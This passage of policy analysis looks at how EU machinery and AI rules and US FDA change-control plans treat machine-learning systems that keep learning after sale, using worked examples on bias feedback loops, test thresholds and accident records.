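The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that the term covers safety systems built with machine learning even if nothing in them changes after sale. On this reading, a camera trained to recognise people counts because it learned its behaviour in training and can respond to scenes that were not in its training data. Intertek's examples include reinforcement learners that are frozen after training. The company sells compliance services, so it stands to gain from a broad reading, and it cites no court ruling or official guidance in support.

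Mahler treats self-evolving machines as self-learning ones. He worries that a machine may learn behaviour that its initial risk assessment did not cover. A frozen model can also surprise its maker, but it does not learn new behaviour through use.

The wording seems to favour the narrower reading. The regulation refers to self-evolving behaviour "using machine learning approaches", and the words "self-evolving behaviour" would add almost nothing if every product of machine learning were self-evolving. The regulation's list of safety components also has separate entries for software and for self-evolving components, so a frozen model could belong under software.

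Intertek has a better argument from the law's purpose. Mahler cites an introductory passage that justifies the stricter treatment on grounds of opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data. A frozen neural network depends on its training data and is just as opaque as one that keeps learning.

The European Commission had not settled the question by November 2026. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission had released four chapters of its official guide, none about AI. The group writing that guide had not fully approved its draft on AI safety functions. The official guide will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

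Which reading is correct affects what a maker gains by freezing a model. Under the narrow reading, a frozen camera system avoids the compulsory assessment for self-evolving components, though other rules for devices that detect people may still apply. Under Intertek's reading, the maker needs an independent assessment whether or not it freezes the system, so it has less reason to do so.

Intertek notes that the vast majority of deployed models are static. If Intertek's reading of "self-evolving" prevails, most components certified as such will probably not learn after sale, and the number of certificates will be a poor measure of how many machines keep learning.

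### The AI Act's provisions on continued learning

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants. If a high-risk system continues to learn after sale, Article 15 requires its maker to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs.

Suppose a hiring tool shortlists 60 men and 40 women from two equally qualified groups, then retrains on the people who were hired. The odds in favour of men start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. If each round of retraining multiplies them by 1.5 again, the men's share of the shortlist rises from 60 per cent to

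1.5² / (1 + 1.5²) ≈ 69 per cent

after one round and 77 per cent after two. The maker could weaken the loop by shortlisting some applicants at random, so that the tool also learns about people it would have rejected. The shop's refund agent has a similar loop between refunds and ratings. But handling refunds is not among the high-risk uses that the Act lists, so Article 15 probably would not apply to it.

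Under Article 43, a high-risk system normally needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that continues to learn, changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial if the maker determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The maker of the hiring tool might declare, for example, that it will retrain monthly and keep the shortlisting rates for men and women within five percentage points of each other. If the gap grew to ten points, the exemption would no longer cover the change, but the maker would find out only if it measured the gap.

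The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amendment, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market before its date keeps a grace period, and identical units can still go on sale, as long as the design does not change significantly. The maker of a learning system might therefore have to decide whether what the system has learned counts as a significant design change, a question it could avoid by freezing the system.

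The omnibus also took machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk rules. Medical devices and toys remain fully covered, according to the law firm Freshfields. The Commission must write equivalent requirements for machinery into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the list of AI Act provisions that these requirements must reflect. The list includes the part of the Act that contains Article 15, so the feedback rule should carry over to machines, but it does not include Article 43. Unless the Commission adds something similar to Article 43, planned changes to a learning machine will depend on the Machinery Regulation's own exemption for modifications that the maker foresaw or planned. That exemption does not require the maker to state how performance may change.

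In Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, the European Trade Union Confederation objects that the move leaves AI safeguards for machinery unsettled for two years. It also fears that the Commission may weaken them in the transfer. The objection about delay is weaker than it looks, because the AI Act's own rules for products will not apply until August 2028 either. The risk of weaker safeguards is hard to assess before a draft exists.

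The confederation also writes that the Machinery Regulation has no AI-specific obligations equivalent to the Act's. It has none on bias or training data quality, but it restricts self-evolving machines. EUROGIP points out in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the existing safety requirements apply in full in the meantime.

### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a range of changes to a medical device in advance. A maker normally has to apply again before changing a device significantly, but since December 2022 US law has let it submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the changes in it without a new application.

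A plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in brain scans (the device and its figures are invented).

1. The description allows the company to retrain the software on images from new models of scanner. It does not allow the company to extend the software to children or to other diseases.
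2. The protocol requires a test on 200 scans that show bleeding and that no version has trained on. The lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate must be at least 90 per cent. A similar test limits false alarms.
3. The impact assessment considers, among other things, whether better results on new scanners could come with worse results on old ones, and how the tests would reveal this.

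If a retrained version finds 190 of the 200 cases, its detection rate is 95 per cent, with an interval from about 91 to 97 per cent, and the company can release it. A version that finds 184 has a rate of 92 per cent, but its interval goes down to about 87 per cent, so the company has to keep the old version.

A badly designed protocol could let the device get much worse through a series of approved updates. Suppose it required only that each version's detection rate be at most one percentage point lower than the previous version's. After ten updates, the rate could fall from 95 to 85 per cent without the device failing a test. Setting a fixed minimum rate prevents this, as does comparing every version with the original.

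Repeated testing makes it more likely that an unacceptable version will pass by luck. If the company independently tests 20 unacceptable versions, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 per cent. A system that retrains itself can easily produce 20 candidates. The protocol therefore has to limit the number of attempts or make each test stricter, much as Ray divides the permitted risk among an agent's actions. Cutting each version's chance of passing to 0.25 per cent would bring the overall chance down to about 5 per cent.

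These plans limit learning more firmly than a general promise to monitor the device, because the maker has to name the permitted changes and the pass mark before it sees the results. They suit a device with one measurable task. A comparable plan for the refund agent would need a test set of justified and baseless claims, and someone would have to update it as customers made new kinds of claims. The plan would also have to cover the agent's notes and scripts.

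An authorised plan is evidence that the FDA found the proposed changes and tests acceptable. It does not show that the maker has used the plan, that patients were safe afterwards, or that the device learns by itself. A plan can cover updates that engineers make as well as automatic ones. If the company retrains its software centrally and sends the same tested version to every hospital, a good safety record would be evidence that slow, supervised updating is safe. It would be much weaker evidence about software that adjusted itself separately in each hospital, because the versions could diverge and each would need its own test.

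### What accident records can show

The Machinery Regulation requires member states to send the Commission accident data every five years, with the first set due by 20 July 2025. That set predates the new rules, so it cannot show whether they work. The next is due in July 2030, when the rules will have applied for three and a half years, though the AI requirements that the Commission still has to add may have applied for only two.

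Even a low number of accidents would be hard to interpret. At the European Commission's 2025 meeting, the standards representative said that few machines appeared to use AI-based safety systems. By the calculation used for the X-62A's flight hours, a year without an accident on 100 learning machines would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about three accidents a year among them. Adding 10,000 frozen machines to the record could make it look much more reassuring but would add no evidence about learning.

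The European Union requires makers of self-evolving machines with software-based safety systems to build them so that they can record data on their safety decisions, and to have that data kept for one year. It also requires a log of each new version of the safety software, kept for five years after the upload. An investigator could use the two together to see whether a machine's safety decisions changed after an update.

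But the regulation requires these records only so that national authorities can check compliance on request. It gives outside researchers no right to see them. The one-year period is also short for a system that changes slowly. If the camera took two years to start overlooking people in dark clothing, the record of how it first behaved could be gone by the time somebody was hurt.
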